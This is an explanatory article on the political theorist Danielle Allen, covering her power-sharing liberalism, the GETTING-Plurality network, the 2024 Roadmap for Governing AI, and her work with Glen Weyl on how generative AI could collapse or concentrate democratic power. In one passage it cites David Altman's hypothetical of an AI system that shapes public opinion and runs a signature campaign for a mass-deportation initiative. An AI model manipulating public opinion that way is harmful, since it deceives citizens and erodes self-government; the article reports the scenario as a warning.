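# Danielle Allen on AI, democracy and power-sharing liberalism

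## Power-sharing liberalism and the Harvard groups that apply it to technology

Danielle Allen is an American political theorist and a professor at Harvard University. She writes about what makes democracies work and why they fail, and in recent years has applied that work to artificial intelligence. Her central claim about AI is that the public, rather than the firms that build it, should steer the technology so that political and economic power stays widely spread. Most AI policy deals with harms such as biased decisions or lost privacy. Allen wants governments to prevent those harms, and also to keep people from losing their share in governing themselves, a harm the usual lists omit. Much of her writing on AI is co-authored, but it rests on her own theory, which she calls power-sharing liberalism.

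Allen trained as a classicist before turning to political theory, and she still draws many of her examples from the Athenians and the American founders. She has held a MacArthur fellowship and co-chaired the commission behind *Our Common Purpose*, a 2020 report from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences with more than thirty proposals for reforming American democracy. For some years she directed Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics. She convened groups there on problems ranging from Covid-19 testing to AI governance, according to the notes to the New York Times podcast interview *This Philosopher Wants Liberals to Take Political Power Seriously*. She ran unsuccessfully for governor of Massachusetts in the 2022 election.

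She still headed the Safra Center in May 2023, when the Harvard Gazette covered her new book in *Danielle Allen thinks our democracy needs renovation* (2023). By January 2024 she directed the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, part of the Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation at Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of public policy. She also campaigns outside Harvard and wants her theory to be used. FairVote's *Dr. Danielle Allen* lists her as chair of the board of FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting, and founder of Partners In Democracy.

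### Why a share in governing counts as a basic freedom

Allen set out power-sharing liberalism in *Justice by Means of Democracy* (2023) as a correction of John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is the most influential book in recent English-language political philosophy. Rawls argued that a just society must protect a list of basic liberties and, within that limit, give people fair opportunities and allow economic inequality only where the worst-off gain from it. His list mixed negative liberties, which are freedoms from interference (such as those of conscience, expression, property and bodily safety), with positive liberties, which are freedoms to take part in governing by voting, running for office or otherwise shaping shared rules.

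Rawls said that neither kind of liberty outranked the other, but Allen objects that he did not keep to this. He allowed that historical circumstances might justify reducing political liberty, but never the loss of freedom of conscience, and in the revised edition he referred in passing to the "more central" freedoms that a society should realize first. Allen gives this remark a lot of weight because she thinks a theorist's real ideals are the ones he refuses to give up when conditions are bad, and Rawls was willing to give up the vote in those conditions.

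Allen bases her case for democracy on a claim about human nature, that people flourish when they chart their own course in life. Laws, customs and the rules of organizations limit what everyone can choose, and a person with no hand in making those limits lives, to that extent, under other people's rules. Full autonomy therefore includes helping to write the rules, so taking part in politics is part of autonomy as well as a way of protecting it. She concludes that only democracy can offer this to everyone equally.

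The two kinds of freedom also support each other. Religious dissenters in seventeenth-century England used freedom of association, which looks like a private right, to challenge the monarch as well as to worship. Allen argues that the Chinese government restricts this freedom today partly to stop people from forming political alliances.

Allen calls both kinds "non-sacrificeable", but the term is weaker than it sounds, because she allows governments to trade one against the other in some cases. She objects to theories that decide in advance which should prevail. In her view, officials must first look for an arrangement that protects both, and may choose between them, case by case, only after exhausting that search. This rule would remove the standing excuse for postponing democracy until people are richer or safer, but it would give little help to an official who had to decide in a true emergency.

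In a review also titled *Justice by Means of Democracy*, the political theorist Clarissa Rile Hayward (2023) finds Allen's picture of flourishing plausible. But she says politics drains some members of her own family so much that it gets in the way of living well, and they seem to thrive by turning to art, faith or study instead. She does not see how to decide between rival pictures of the good life.

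Allen's book already contains a partial answer, because it responds to a similar point from Rawls, who thought only a few people would give much of their time to politics. Allen replies that a state cannot stay neutral among ways of life. It has to decide about war, taxes, marriage and abortion, and its decisions feel neutral only to people whose culture is close to that of the people in power, so everyone else needs a say. This is a good argument for *having* a share in government, but it gives much less support to the stronger claim, which Hayward doubts, that *using* the share is part of a full human life. In another review of *Justice by Means of Democracy*, John Davenport (2024) suggests that many citizens may prefer to hand most of their share to others, and asks whether that is acceptable so long as the combined effect does not let one group dominate another.

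### Difference without domination

Allen takes her idea of domination from the philosopher Philip Pettit. To be dominated is to live under someone's arbitrary control, even if that person never uses it. She illustrates this with Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband lets her do almost anything she likes. Nora is still not free, because her liberty depends on his goodwill.

Freedom itself can produce domination. People who can associate as they please mostly choose others like themselves, and the groups they form tend to keep jobs, schooling and useful contacts for their own members, often without any ill will toward outsiders. After a generation or two, some groups have power over others. Under Allen's principle of difference without domination, a society should accept these groups but try to remove that power. It should look for patterns of social difference, ask whether each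 one arises from domination or supports it, and where it does, rewrite the rules that keep it going.

Allen's main example is racial segregation in the United States, whose defenders appealed to freedom of association. Rawls answered that segregation denied Black Americans the same freedom and so failed to protect liberty equally. Allen agrees but thinks this answer is incomplete. She writes that freedom to choose one's associates is freedom to discriminate, so even an equal right of association can lead to a system that shuts some citizens out of power. In her view, segregation was wrong both because it protected liberty unequally and because it excluded Black Americans from power. She favors encouraging ties that cross group lines, which makes housing, zoning, transport and school districts questions of basic rights. Davenport, a sympathetic reader, points out that such policies will have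 to limit or burden some negative liberties, for instance if a government tries to mix populations that have sorted themselves.

Allen judges economic policy the same way. Rawls asked whether inequality benefits the worst-off, while Allen asks whether it weakens citizens' political power. A benefit that raises poor people's incomes but makes them dependent on officials might satisfy Rawls's principle and fail hers. Her test also helps identify causes that a study of incomes alone would miss. She argues that organized labor in the United States lost influence partly because the workforce came to include about eleven million undocumented immigrants who cannot vote, and that policy then shifted in favor of the better-off. Davenport notes that Allen avoids specific targets for redistribution and wishes she offered firmer principles about who should get what.

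### Four propositions about technology

*A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to technology. Its six authors, who report contributing equally, reviewed the approaches of China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They concluded that the democracies in this group had frameworks for protecting individual rights, but little to guide a society that wants to decide where the technology should go. Their alternative consists of four linked propositions, any of which a reader could reject.

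They begin from the claim that technology ought to advance human flourishing. They argue that the pursuit of profit can work against this, as when chemical companies polluted water until regulators made them bear the cost, or when algorithms that maximize attention harmed mental health. In their view, consumer demand can justify a product with minimal risks but not one with high risks. A defender of markets could reply that a technology has as many purposes as it has users, and that buyers judge their own good better than any agency does. Allen's position is closer to this than it may appear, since she says in her book that nobody can determine another person's happiness and that a community finds out what flourishing is by talking it over. But then "flourishing" has little fixed meaning until the public has had that conversation, and a regulator who wanted to hold an AI company to that standard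 now would have little to measure it by.

Allen and colleagues next argue that flourishing requires individual autonomy. They define autonomy to include a share in public government as well as private freedoms, so anyone who accepts the definition has already conceded most of the next step. A religious believer who ranks obedience above self-direction would reject it. So would a ruler who offers prosperity in exchange for freedom, a bargain that Allen and colleagues compare to products that give people convenience and distraction in place of an understanding of what is happening to them. The comparison is weak for an app that a user can delete, but much stronger when a court or an employer has adopted the system and the people subject to it have no choice.

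Autonomy also requires democracy, because people live under rules that they make together and need a chance to shape them. The authors name five values that support this, including difference without domination and collective ownership of the assets needed for shared governance. Rawls would object that a sound constitution might protect private life well enough even if most citizens leave politics alone. A skeptic could add that one vote among many millions gives a person little say over the rules. *Justice by Means of the Administrative State*, a review of Allen's book in the *Michigan Law Review*, raises the more practical objection that Allen relies on an unlikely hope that healthy legislatures will carry out her ideas. Someone could also want democracy for laws and still leave the design of a chatbot to the company that sells it. The authors answer that technology companies can now alter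 every part of life, so their decisions bind people much as rules do, though how convincing this is depends on the product.

The last of the four propositions concerns the material bases of empowerment. Allen and colleagues argue that autonomy needs an economy that includes everyone in production, and that technology should expand what people can do instead of replacing them. They want public investment and laws that push firms toward public goods such as health and social trust, but not a state takeover of markets. The weak point is the insistence on production. If machines did most of the work and governments shared out the proceeds, people might have security and free time, some of which they could spend on politics. Allen and colleagues think these people would be trading power for prosperity, because a role in the economy provides both. They may well be right, since a population whose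 labor nobody needs has lost one of its main means of pressure. But this is a prediction about how power works, and a defender of universal basic income would dispute it. (In her book Allen says that she does not advocate one.) This proposition also depends more than the other three on what AI turns out to be able to do.

### GETTING-Plurality and the Allen Lab

The Roadmap came out of GETTING-Plurality, a research network whose name stands for Governance of Emerging Technology and Technology Innovations for Next-Generation Governance through Plurality. Plurality here is the view that intelligence takes many forms and that technology should help different people and machines cooperate, not replace people. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics launched the network with Allen as its leader (*Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality*),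 and it is now part of the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation. The lab's *Technology & Democracy* lists the network's leaders as Allen; Sarah Hubbard, the lab's associate director for technology and democracy; and the political scientist Allison Stanger, who was co-director until January 2026. Hubbard and Stanger both co-wrote the Roadmap.

The Roadmap discloses that the network had support from the Omidyar Network Fund, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, the accounting firm EY, the Microsoft Corporation and the Ash Center. Microsoft Research was also among the network's partners at the launch, and Kinney Zalesne, who co-wrote the Roadmap, is a former co-head of corporate strategy at Microsoft. Glen Weyl, an economist who has written with Allen on AI, leads a Microsoft Research project and is a senior adviser to the network, according to the Ash Center's *The Future of Collaborative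 Technology and Democracy*. The Roadmap's entry under competing interests is "Not applicable", which is surprising for a paper about governing an industry in which one of the network's funders is a major company. Readers should know about these ties, although they don't show that Microsoft shaped the argument, and a corporate sponsor would be unlikely to ask for a text that objects to leaving technology with profit-maximizing firms.

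Not all of the lab's members work on Allen's theory. In *Crocodile Tears*, one of the lab's better-known papers, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025) tested how AI models handle moral choices. In April 2025 they ran GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fifteen times each on dilemmas from an earlier psychological study. Some dilemmas set a "sacred" value against an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against profit, and others set two ordinary values against each other. The hardest, which the researchers call tragic, set two sacred values against each other. In one, a chief executive can pay for safer factories or for less pollution, but not both.

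In every run the models preferred the sacred value to the ordinary one, and like people, they rated tragic choices as much harder than that easy case. But people also find tragic choices harder than choices between two ordinary values, whereas the models overall rated them about equally hard. People faced with a tragic choice also split roughly evenly between the options, while the models chose with more certainty, even though they had called the choice difficult. The authors see this as a lack of coherence that makes the models less trustworthy.

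The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-4o gave the human pattern of difficulty ratings in 87 percent of its runs and Claude in only 7 percent, so the result does not describe AI models in general. Fifteen runs of one model are also not much like fifteen people. A person can find a decision agonizing and still make it firmly, so the mismatch does not necessarily show bad faith. All four models are now old, but the method is easy to repeat on newer ones, which is probably its main value.

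The lab and InnovateUS, which trains public employees, also ran workshops on using AI to make public consultation cheaper and more systematic, according to the Ash Center's *Democracy and AI*. The center also offers a free online course, Designing Democratic Engagement with AI, that teaches officials to plan, run and learn from such consultations.

Allen co-wrote the lab's largest recent study, *The Landscape of Digital Civic Infrastructure in Massachusetts* (Hubbard, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which examines the digital tools that connect residents with local government. It compares representative government to a spinal cord with three parts: citizens' voices reach officials, officials decide, and agencies carry out the decisions. According to the lab's summary, the researchers interviewed municipal leaders and analyzed 58 of the state's 351 municipalities.

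They found that town websites are better at taking payments than at showing residents how the town makes its decisions. Meetings that people can join online often don't allow two-way participation. Early experiments with AI look promising, but tools that help officials weigh a decision are scarce. One obstacle is the Massachusetts Open Meeting Law, which is meant to keep government open. The Ash Center warns in a follow-up guide that an official can violate the law just by liking a colleague's post about public business.

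Hubbard and colleagues mapped the tools but did not test whether better ones make a town more democratic. They cite research from Michigan that should temper expectations, because it found that where broadband was more available, turnout was higher among urban residents but lower among rural ones.

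## How AI could break down or concentrate democratic power

Allen objected to the AI industry's main goal before ChatGPT was released. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), whose seven authors included Allen and Glen Weyl, argued that it was a mistake to aim for machines that match people and then surpass them at everything. The paper criticized "actually existing AI", meaning the program that OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory had set themselves and were funding, but did not object to neural networks as such.

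They wrote that this program measured progress by competition with humans and prized machines that work without human help. They thought this led to centralization, because a laboratory that wants credit for a machine that thinks for itself will spend as much as it can on the machine and involve as few people as possible. Their example was GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. By their account, Microsoft put $1 billion into developing it in a single year, through a staff of about 150. They estimated this was roughly as much per employee as the Soviet Union invested in 1975 per employee of its central planning agency.

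The authors also thought that the industry misunderstood intelligence by trying to build machines that work alone. People owe much of their problem-solving ability to communication, institutions and shared memory, and early humans who lacked these made very slow progress even with stone tools. The authors' alternative was plurality, and they added that people should help set technology's goals and that technology should grow out of many separate projects. They cited the personal computer, Wikipedia and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which helped medical researchers by doing something people were bad at.

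### What has held up since 2021

Language models partly support the claim about intelligence, since they learn from text that millions of people wrote. But they also work alone for long stretches. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best closed models can do tasks that take a person eight to twelve hours. The word "unproductive" was wrong if it meant that pursuing general systems would yield little of use. The paper praised Copilot, a programming assistant, as a departure from the GPT-3 approach, yet Copilot's first version ran on a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had further trained on code. The same general model can replace a programmer or help one, depending on how an employer uses it.

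They also make an economic claim, which is harder to dismiss. Technology displaces workers from some tasks and creates new tasks for them, and in the United States the two effects roughly balanced from 1947 to 1987. Since then, displacement has outpaced the creation of new tasks, labor's share of income has fallen and productivity growth has slowed. They cite an estimate by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that automation accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the rise in wage inequality, but concede that this automation did not rely on the tools now called AI. The figures are evidence that replacing workers can leave society worse off, but they can't settle whether general AI will do so. They expect the worst results when a machine is about as good as a person, because it then takes the job without adding much output. That argument weakens as machines become much better than people, although it then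 matters even more who receives the gains.

Whether the industry's program concentrates power depends on the kind of power. Companies such as Moonshot AI in China release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026. A lead that short makes it hard for companies with closed models to monopolize AI capabilities.

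Control over *making* the models has spread much less. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full recipe for its training data, so outsiders can adapt these models but can't rebuild them. Running a large model also takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand exceeded its computing capacity, as Scientific American reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. A few companies still mostly decide what to build, though there are exceptions, such as a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released all of it.

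### Collapse

In *The Real Dangers of Generative AI*, Allen and Weyl (2024) describe two ways a democracy could fail because of generative foundation models, their term for large general models such as GPT-4 that produce text, images and other content. These models could destroy the systems of identity, privacy and shared information that democracy depends on, which Allen and Weyl call collapse, or help put power under a single will, which they call singularity.

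The account of collapse draws on *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* by Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin (2023). The paper argues that people communicate well when they know who is speaking and in what setting, and can trust that what they say will stay in that setting. Generative models weaken both kinds of confidence.

AI could make it harder to verify identity, and officials can't run a fair election if they can't tell who is entitled to vote. A bank or a government checks who someone is by their body, what they know or what they hold. Allen and Weyl expect biometric checks and physical keys that nobody can copy to hold up fairly well. They worry about anything a machine can reproduce, such as the contents of a driver's license or passport. Officials might then rely more on secrets, such as the name of a person's primary school, but models are also getting better at working these out, and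 any fraudster may soon be able to use them to do so cheaply.

The same fall in cost weakens privacy. Much of what people consider private is safe only because few people have the skill to uncover it, and those few are expensive to hire. AI models make that skill available to everyone, including governments that want to know what their opponents are planning. This would harm democracy even if nobody were deceived, because people need somewhere private to organize before they can challenge those in power.

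Allen and Weyl illustrate the loss of shared understanding with an image from Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*. In the book, the lower classes receive digital entertainment that prevents them from acting together, while the ruling elite all read the same printed newspaper and coordinate easily. Citizens who each receive a different account of events would still have free speech but few common facts to argue about. This is the most speculative part of the account because it depends on people giving up the sources they now share, whereas the threats to identity and privacy need only cheaper tools.

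### Singularity

Allen and Weyl use "singularity" to mean any future in which a single will dominates social life. The word usually refers to the moment when machine intelligence escapes human control, but they see little difference between domination by a machine and domination by a company, a technical elite or an authoritarian state, since each would end self-government.

They compare OpenAI with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. OpenAI then had a few hundred employees and, by their account, tens of billions of dollars from Microsoft and other investors. The Manhattan Project had a similar budget after adjusting for inflation, but they estimate it had more than a thousand times the staff and at least a hundred times as many core scientists and engineers. The project also had one task and then shut down, while OpenAI wants to put its technology into most parts of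 the economy permanently.

Headcount is an unreliable measure of concentrated power. The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at about 125,000, which was at most a few hundred times the size of OpenAI's, and OpenAI has since grown to thousands of employees. Most of those 125,000 people didn't know what they were building, so their number did nothing to make the project accountable. Whatever accountability it had came from answering to an elected president, and OpenAI answers to no elected official. Allen and Weyl come closer to this argument about accountability when they point out that even a dictator has to work through layers of officials. A few engineers, by contrast, can change how a model behaves for all its users at once.

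They also see concentration across the wider economy. Labor's share of national income in most developed countries has fallen by about 10 percent since its peak in the 1970s, which they blame on technology that replaces workers and on growing market power. Most of this decline came before generative AI, so companies are releasing the models into economies where workers' share of income had already shrunk.

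### Why each simple remedy worsens the other danger

A government that feared only collapse could put the technology under tight central control, which would give more power to whoever held it, or slow it down, which might hand the lead to authoritarian states. If it feared only singularity, it could encourage the quick, free release of powerful models, but forgers and fraudsters would then have them too, and collapse would come sooner. Autocracies face an easier problem because their power is already concentrated, so they need to fear only disorder.

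Events since 2024 suggest that the dilemma is real but less strict than this. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model had the cybersecurity skills closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. A dangerous skill soon spreads beyond the company that first develops it, but defenders get about half a year to prepare. Supporters of openness also accept some limits. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues that a democracy cannot beat China at centralization and should not try, but grants that nobody should give an unverified stranger the means to make a pathogen. A country could restrict a few such capabilities and leave the rest open, a line Allen and her co-authors tried to draw in the Roadmap.

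Allen and Weyl sort the possible responses into retreat, containment and mobilization. Retreat means relying less on digital communication and more on meeting in person. Containment means detecting AI-generated content, labeling it and limiting its harm, usually with watermarks. Mobilization means using generative models and modern cryptography to make democratic institutions stronger than they were before.

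They reject retreat because it would leave the digital world to authoritarian governments. Allen expects some retreat anyway, and told Gultasli in the interview *Prof. Allen* (2026) that people will fall back on those they actually know. They argue that containment works against bad actors only if nearly the whole world adopts it, and that the rules it needs tend to leave development to a few unaccountable firms.

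The boundary between containment and mobilization is blurry. Allen and Weyl count watermarking as containment, but Jain and colleagues, whom they cite for these strategies, count it as mobilization because it could set a new and higher standard of authenticity. A government can use both strategies, and Allen and Weyl say only that retreat and containment are not enough by themselves. They want to mobilize technology in the fields of identity, media and voice.

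### Identity

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Suppose a website must check that a visitor is at least 18. The government has already given the visitor a cryptographically signed digital credential that contains their birth date. The visitor's phone computes a proof that the signature is valid and that the birth date was at least 18 years ago. The website checks this proof using the government's public key. This confirms that the visitor is old enough without revealing their name or birth date.

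Allen and Weyl's working example is Estonia, where people use all public services online through a secure system that private companies also use. Service providers need permission to use government data about a person, and the law punishes misuse. The opposite case is the American Social Security number, which people must routinely give out even though institutions treat it as proof of identity.

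The argument for better identity systems is strong, but it has little to do with generative AI, because these systems rely mostly on cryptography. They also make the state more important, since no cryptographic proof can correct a credential that an official gave to the wrong person. The argument is also in some tension with Allen and Weyl's own worries about privacy. They suggest that some analysis of personal data that now seems intrusive may soon stop seeming so, because cryptography can limit what the analysis reveals. Abdou Moussa El-Bermawy, who translated the essay into Arabic, added a note calling this suggestion contentious.

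### Media and the arithmetic of Pol.is

For the media, Allen and Weyl want software that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Community Notes, on the social network X, favors comments on posts when users with different views all rate the comments as helpful. vTaiwan, a public consultation process in Taiwan, has used the program Pol.is for a similar purpose.

In a hypothetical example, a town uses Pol.is to ask 100 residents about holiday rentals. Residents write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. They cannot reply to one another, which removes the usual opportunity to quarrel. The software records the votes in a grid with a row for each resident and a column for each statement, using 1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement and 0 for a pass. It then groups residents with similar rows. Here it finds 80 people who mostly favor rentals and 20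 who mostly oppose them.

| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Agree in total | Score across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners should be free to rent to visitors | 76 (95%) | 2 (10%) | 78 | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 |
| The town should ban holiday rentals | 4 (5%) | 18 (90%) | 22 | 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 |
| Owners should register rentals and pay hotel tax | 56 (70%) | 16 (80%) | 72 | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 |

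Free rental would win an ordinary vote, with 78 votes to 72 for registration. Pol.is instead multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement, so a statement scores well only if every group supports it, and registration wins easily. (The real formula also corrects slightly for groups with few votes.) Officials can then start from registration when they write the rules, but they don't have to.

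An attacker could exploit the same arithmetic. Suppose a landlord opens 20 fake accounts that all vote against registration, and the software treats them as a third group. Registration's score falls from 0.56 to almost nothing, although no real resident has changed their mind. Allen and Weyl acknowledge that current systems assume good faith and that this is unlikely to last. A town that wants to rely on Pol.is therefore needs a way to check that each account belongs to a different resident. It also has to watch for bland statements that score well because hardly anyone disagrees with them, such as that streets should be safe.

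Participation in such exercises is easier to show than their effect on decisions. Siddarth and colleagues reported that more than half of Taiwan's 24 million people had used vTaiwan or Join, a related government platform. In vTaiwan's best-known case, a 2015 consultation on Uber, points of agreement contributed to the rules the government later adopted.

The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*, the transcript of a 2025 panel, gives newer examples. Puja Ohlhaver, a researcher at GETTING-Plurality, described how a tool called Talk to the City showed candidates for governor of Tokyo where voters agreed and disagreed. She also described Engaged California, which gathered public views after the state's wildfires. Both gave politicians a clearer picture of public opinion, but she did not point to a decision that either had changed. The moderator, Mike Masnick, observed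 that Pol.is was a decade old and still not widely used. One likely reason is that a clear public consensus limits what officials can do, and Allen and Weyl expect people in office to defend the status quo.

### Voice

Allen and Weyl expect this resistance, so they think new forms of participation should develop at the edges of formal politics, perhaps in towns first. They take the idea from Hannah Arendt, who wrote that American colonists had practiced local self-government and come to see it as legitimate before they held power as a nation.

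AI companies are another place to begin. Anthropic used Pol.is to let members of the public help write a constitution for Claude, the list of principles it trains the model to follow. Allen and Weyl report that this greatly reduced the model's bias against people with disabilities. OpenAI supported its own experiments, some with quadratic voting. In this system, each person has a fixed budget of credits, and the cost of votes on an issue is the square of their number, so one vote costs one credit, two cost four and three cost nine. People can show how strongly they feel about an issue, but dominating it takes many credits.

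Anthropic's exercise changed how a model behaved, but the company chose the question, edited the answers and remained free to ignore them. Allen's theory gives a reason to want more, since a public that a company consults by choice is in much the same position as Nora in *A Doll's House*, whose freedom depends on her husband's goodwill.

Allen and Weyl also imagine models that hold detailed conversations with huge numbers of citizens, report the results to decision-makers and eventually serve as interactive advisers on public questions. They leave open how much people should trust such advisers and how many citizens must take part before the results should count.

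Making participation easier would also help manipulators. The political scientist David Altman, in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, describes a scenario in which an AI system shapes public opinion, drafts a legally airtight citizens' initiative for mass deportation and runs the signature campaign. The system does in days what once took activists years. Checking identities would not stop this, because the signatures would come from real voters.

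### The slower dangers after 2024

Allen and Weyl published their essay at the start of a year in which many experts expected AI to disrupt elections around the world. Looking back on that year in *AI’s Real Dangers for Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley (2025) describe chatbots that imitated politicians, cartoon avatars that campaigns used to repair their candidates' images, and sexual images of women running for office, made without the women's consent. But they think the longer-term risks now deserve more attention.

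They predict that AI may replace communication between citizens and politicians, concentrate wealth and power until only a façade of democracy remains, and further weaken the sources of trustworthy news. The concentration of wealth and power is close to what Allen and Weyl mean by singularity. The decline of news overlaps with collapse, but it can happen without forged documents. A country with secure voter rolls could still lose its newspapers for lack of money, and zero-knowledge proofs would not prevent that.

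The worry about political communication also applies to Allen and Weyl's remedies. A model that interviews citizens and reports to officials itself replaces political communication, even if its designers mean well. It might help officials hear from people who never attend a meeting, or it might let politicians avoid facing them. Jackson and Woolley also urge policymakers to rely less on the views of people in the industry, which is hard to reconcile with a plan that counts on OpenAI and Anthropic to host some of the first experiments in democratic control.

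## The 2024 Roadmap for Governing AI

While writing with Weyl about how AI could damage democracy, Allen was also working with five other co-authors on who in government should respond. They released *A Roadmap for Governing AI* as a preprint in January 2024. It reuses parts of memos that the GETTING-Plurality network had sent to the White House. According to the Ash Center, the network's memos covered democracy, economic growth and national security. Most of the paper's advice is therefore for American officials, although the authors think other countries could adapt it. Allen presented the paper at a network workshop, where Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who works on the ethics of technology, commented on it.

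The journal *AI and Ethics* published a revised version in 2025 with a seventh author, Omoaholo Omoakhalen, the founder of Remake Africa. The new abstract puts more emphasis on power-sharing liberalism, which Allen and colleagues now present as humanity's best chance to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding its dangers. It also mentions 17 recommendations, while the preprint lists 16. The preprint's list omits the boldest proposals, which appear only in the running text: licenses for leading AI laboratories, conditions a lab must meet before it releases a new kind of model, and a global accord.

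### Capabilities risk and interaction risk

A capabilities risk comes from what an AI system itself does, and an interaction risk arises when the system interacts with other social or biological systems. Allen and colleagues explain the difference with software that advises judges on bail. If developers train it on records that reflect racial bias, its advice will repeat the bias, which is a capabilities risk. There is also an interaction risk, because judges may lean on the software until it is in effect making the decision. People could then lose faith in the courts, which would weaken them as institutions.

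Removing the bias could make the judges' dependence worse, since they have more reason to defer to a program that is accurate and fair. The distinction also helps decide who should look for each kind of risk. A developer can test for racial bias before selling the software, but somebody has to watch real courtrooms to find out whether judges still think for themselves. The Roadmap calls for evaluators to check for both kinds of risk during training, before release and after it. Most of the useful evidence about interaction risk will come late, after a court has built its routine around the product.

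Allen and her co-authors think regulators tend to miss such risks because rules on AI borrow from the ethics of medical and behavioral research, which mainly protects the individual subject. Their list includes harms that no individual complaint would reveal, such as a growing gap in power between the public and technology executives, officials who treat opaque software as an arbiter of truth, and conflict between great powers over chips. They classify the worst risks by whose structure and survival is at stake. A risk is catastrophic if it threatens a whole community, genocidal if it threatens a particular ethnic, religious or linguistic group, and existential if it threatens humanity.

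The European Union's AI Act was the most developed law on the subject, and the authors admired much of it. It mostly regulates uses of AI. The draft they worked from covered software that screens job applicants, decides who gets public benefits or predicts whether someone will commit a crime. They found three faults in it:

- It often overlooked harms that come from developing AI, before anyone uses it, such as poor working conditions and damage to the climate.
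- It failed to ban some very dangerous uses, including facial recognition systems linked to human rights abuses.
- It had no strategy for tracking new kinds of harm as systems became more powerful.

Legislators could deal with working conditions and facial recognition by extending the existing rules. But they can't list uses that nobody has thought of yet, so much of the rest of the plan addresses new kinds of harm. The criticism was partly out of date when it appeared. The Roadmap took its list of uses from the EU's 2021 proposal and noted that the final text was not yet available. The law the EU adopted in 2024 also covers general-purpose models, and the developers of the most powerful ones must assess systemic risks and report serious incidents.

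### The six tasks

The roadmap divides AI governance into six tasks. Its measures range from a veto over new models to an appeal to graduates' sense of duty.

Existing agencies would do most of the work of blocking and mitigating harm. Federal and state bodies would apply the consumer protection, labor, health and anti-discrimination laws they already enforce, and would hire people who understand AI. Skeptics of new regulation also accept relying on existing agencies. The International Center for Law & Economics, for example, argues that agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission already police deception and discrimination, whether or not an algorithm is involved.

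Allen and colleagues would add a coordinating AI regulator so that each agency doesn't invent its own standards. Makers of low-risk tools could declare them low-risk and seek a certificate from an independent board with industry backing, and the regulator would audit the board's catalog. It is unclear whether the regulator would be free-standing. They call for that, but later give the role in the United States to the Department of Commerce, which also has the job of promoting American business.

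The roadmap proposes its strongest powers for seeing and mastering emergent capabilities, which are new abilities that appear as models advance. The regulator would license laboratories that do research on models "anticipated to introduce new capabilities". Licensed labs would have to meet standards for security and for continuous evaluation, from training through deployment. The regulator would also set gating criteria, which are conditions a lab must satisfy before it can deploy a model with new capabilities. The Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security would run their own tests, and the Department of Energy would invest in public computing power so that the government wouldn't have to depend on companies for it.

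It is hard to say in advance which labs would need a license, because a lab often learns what a model can do only after training it. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a weaker requirement, to register and report, and based it on the amount of computing power. Computing power is easy to measure, but a firm with better algorithms can build an equally capable model with less of it.

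The authors describe the threats from bad actors better than they assign responsibility for blocking them. They worry about fake declarations attributed to world leaders that could start a conflict, impersonators who get into bank accounts, AI-assisted hacking, and money laundering schemes that exploit gaps between national financial systems. They recommend more transparent systems, international sharing of information about security incidents, more security testing, and a redesign of the digital world that would limit synthetic content, but they don't name anyone who must do these things. The redesign is also in tension with Allen and Weyl's doubts about containing AI-generated content.

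Under the Roadmap, governments would steer AI toward public goods by funding research into uses that the market is unlikely to develop well. They would look for opportunities as carefully as they look for harms. The examples include personalized teaching, drug development and tools that add context to doubtful claims online. Drug development may not fit, since drug companies already have plenty of reason to invest in AI. The Roadmap does not propose a budget or a way of choosing among these uses.

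Building human capital means getting engineers and ethicists into government. Universities with many science and engineering graduates would start expecting their graduates to spend part of their careers in national service, and every agency's AI staff would include people trained in ethics. That expectation would do little to offset the salaries AI companies pay. Yet the plan depends on recruiting these people, because regulators who can't understand a model have to rely on what the lab tells them about it.

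So far the plan moves power from companies to officials, which does little for democracy unless the officials answer to the public. The last task is therefore to strengthen democratic steering capacity, the public's ability to direct the institutions that govern technology. The authors recommend nonpartisan primaries, along with either ranked-choice or approval voting. In ranked-choice voting, people list candidates in order of preference. If nobody has a majority, the last-placed candidate drops out and those ballots go to each voter's next choice, and this repeats until someone wins. In approval voting, people vote for as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most votes wins.

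Under either system, candidates gain from being acceptable to their rivals' supporters, so they have less reason to fill a campaign with AI-generated attacks. This is a sensible guess about incentives, but it applies only to candidates, not to foreign governments or anonymous trolls. Allen, who chairs FairVote, already supports ranked-choice voting, and AI gives her a new reason to. She has since moved democratic reform to the front of the plan. She told Gultasli that asking which rule would rein in a technology company starts at the wrong level, because money in politics and the erosion of voting rights have put American institutions in the hands of small minorities.

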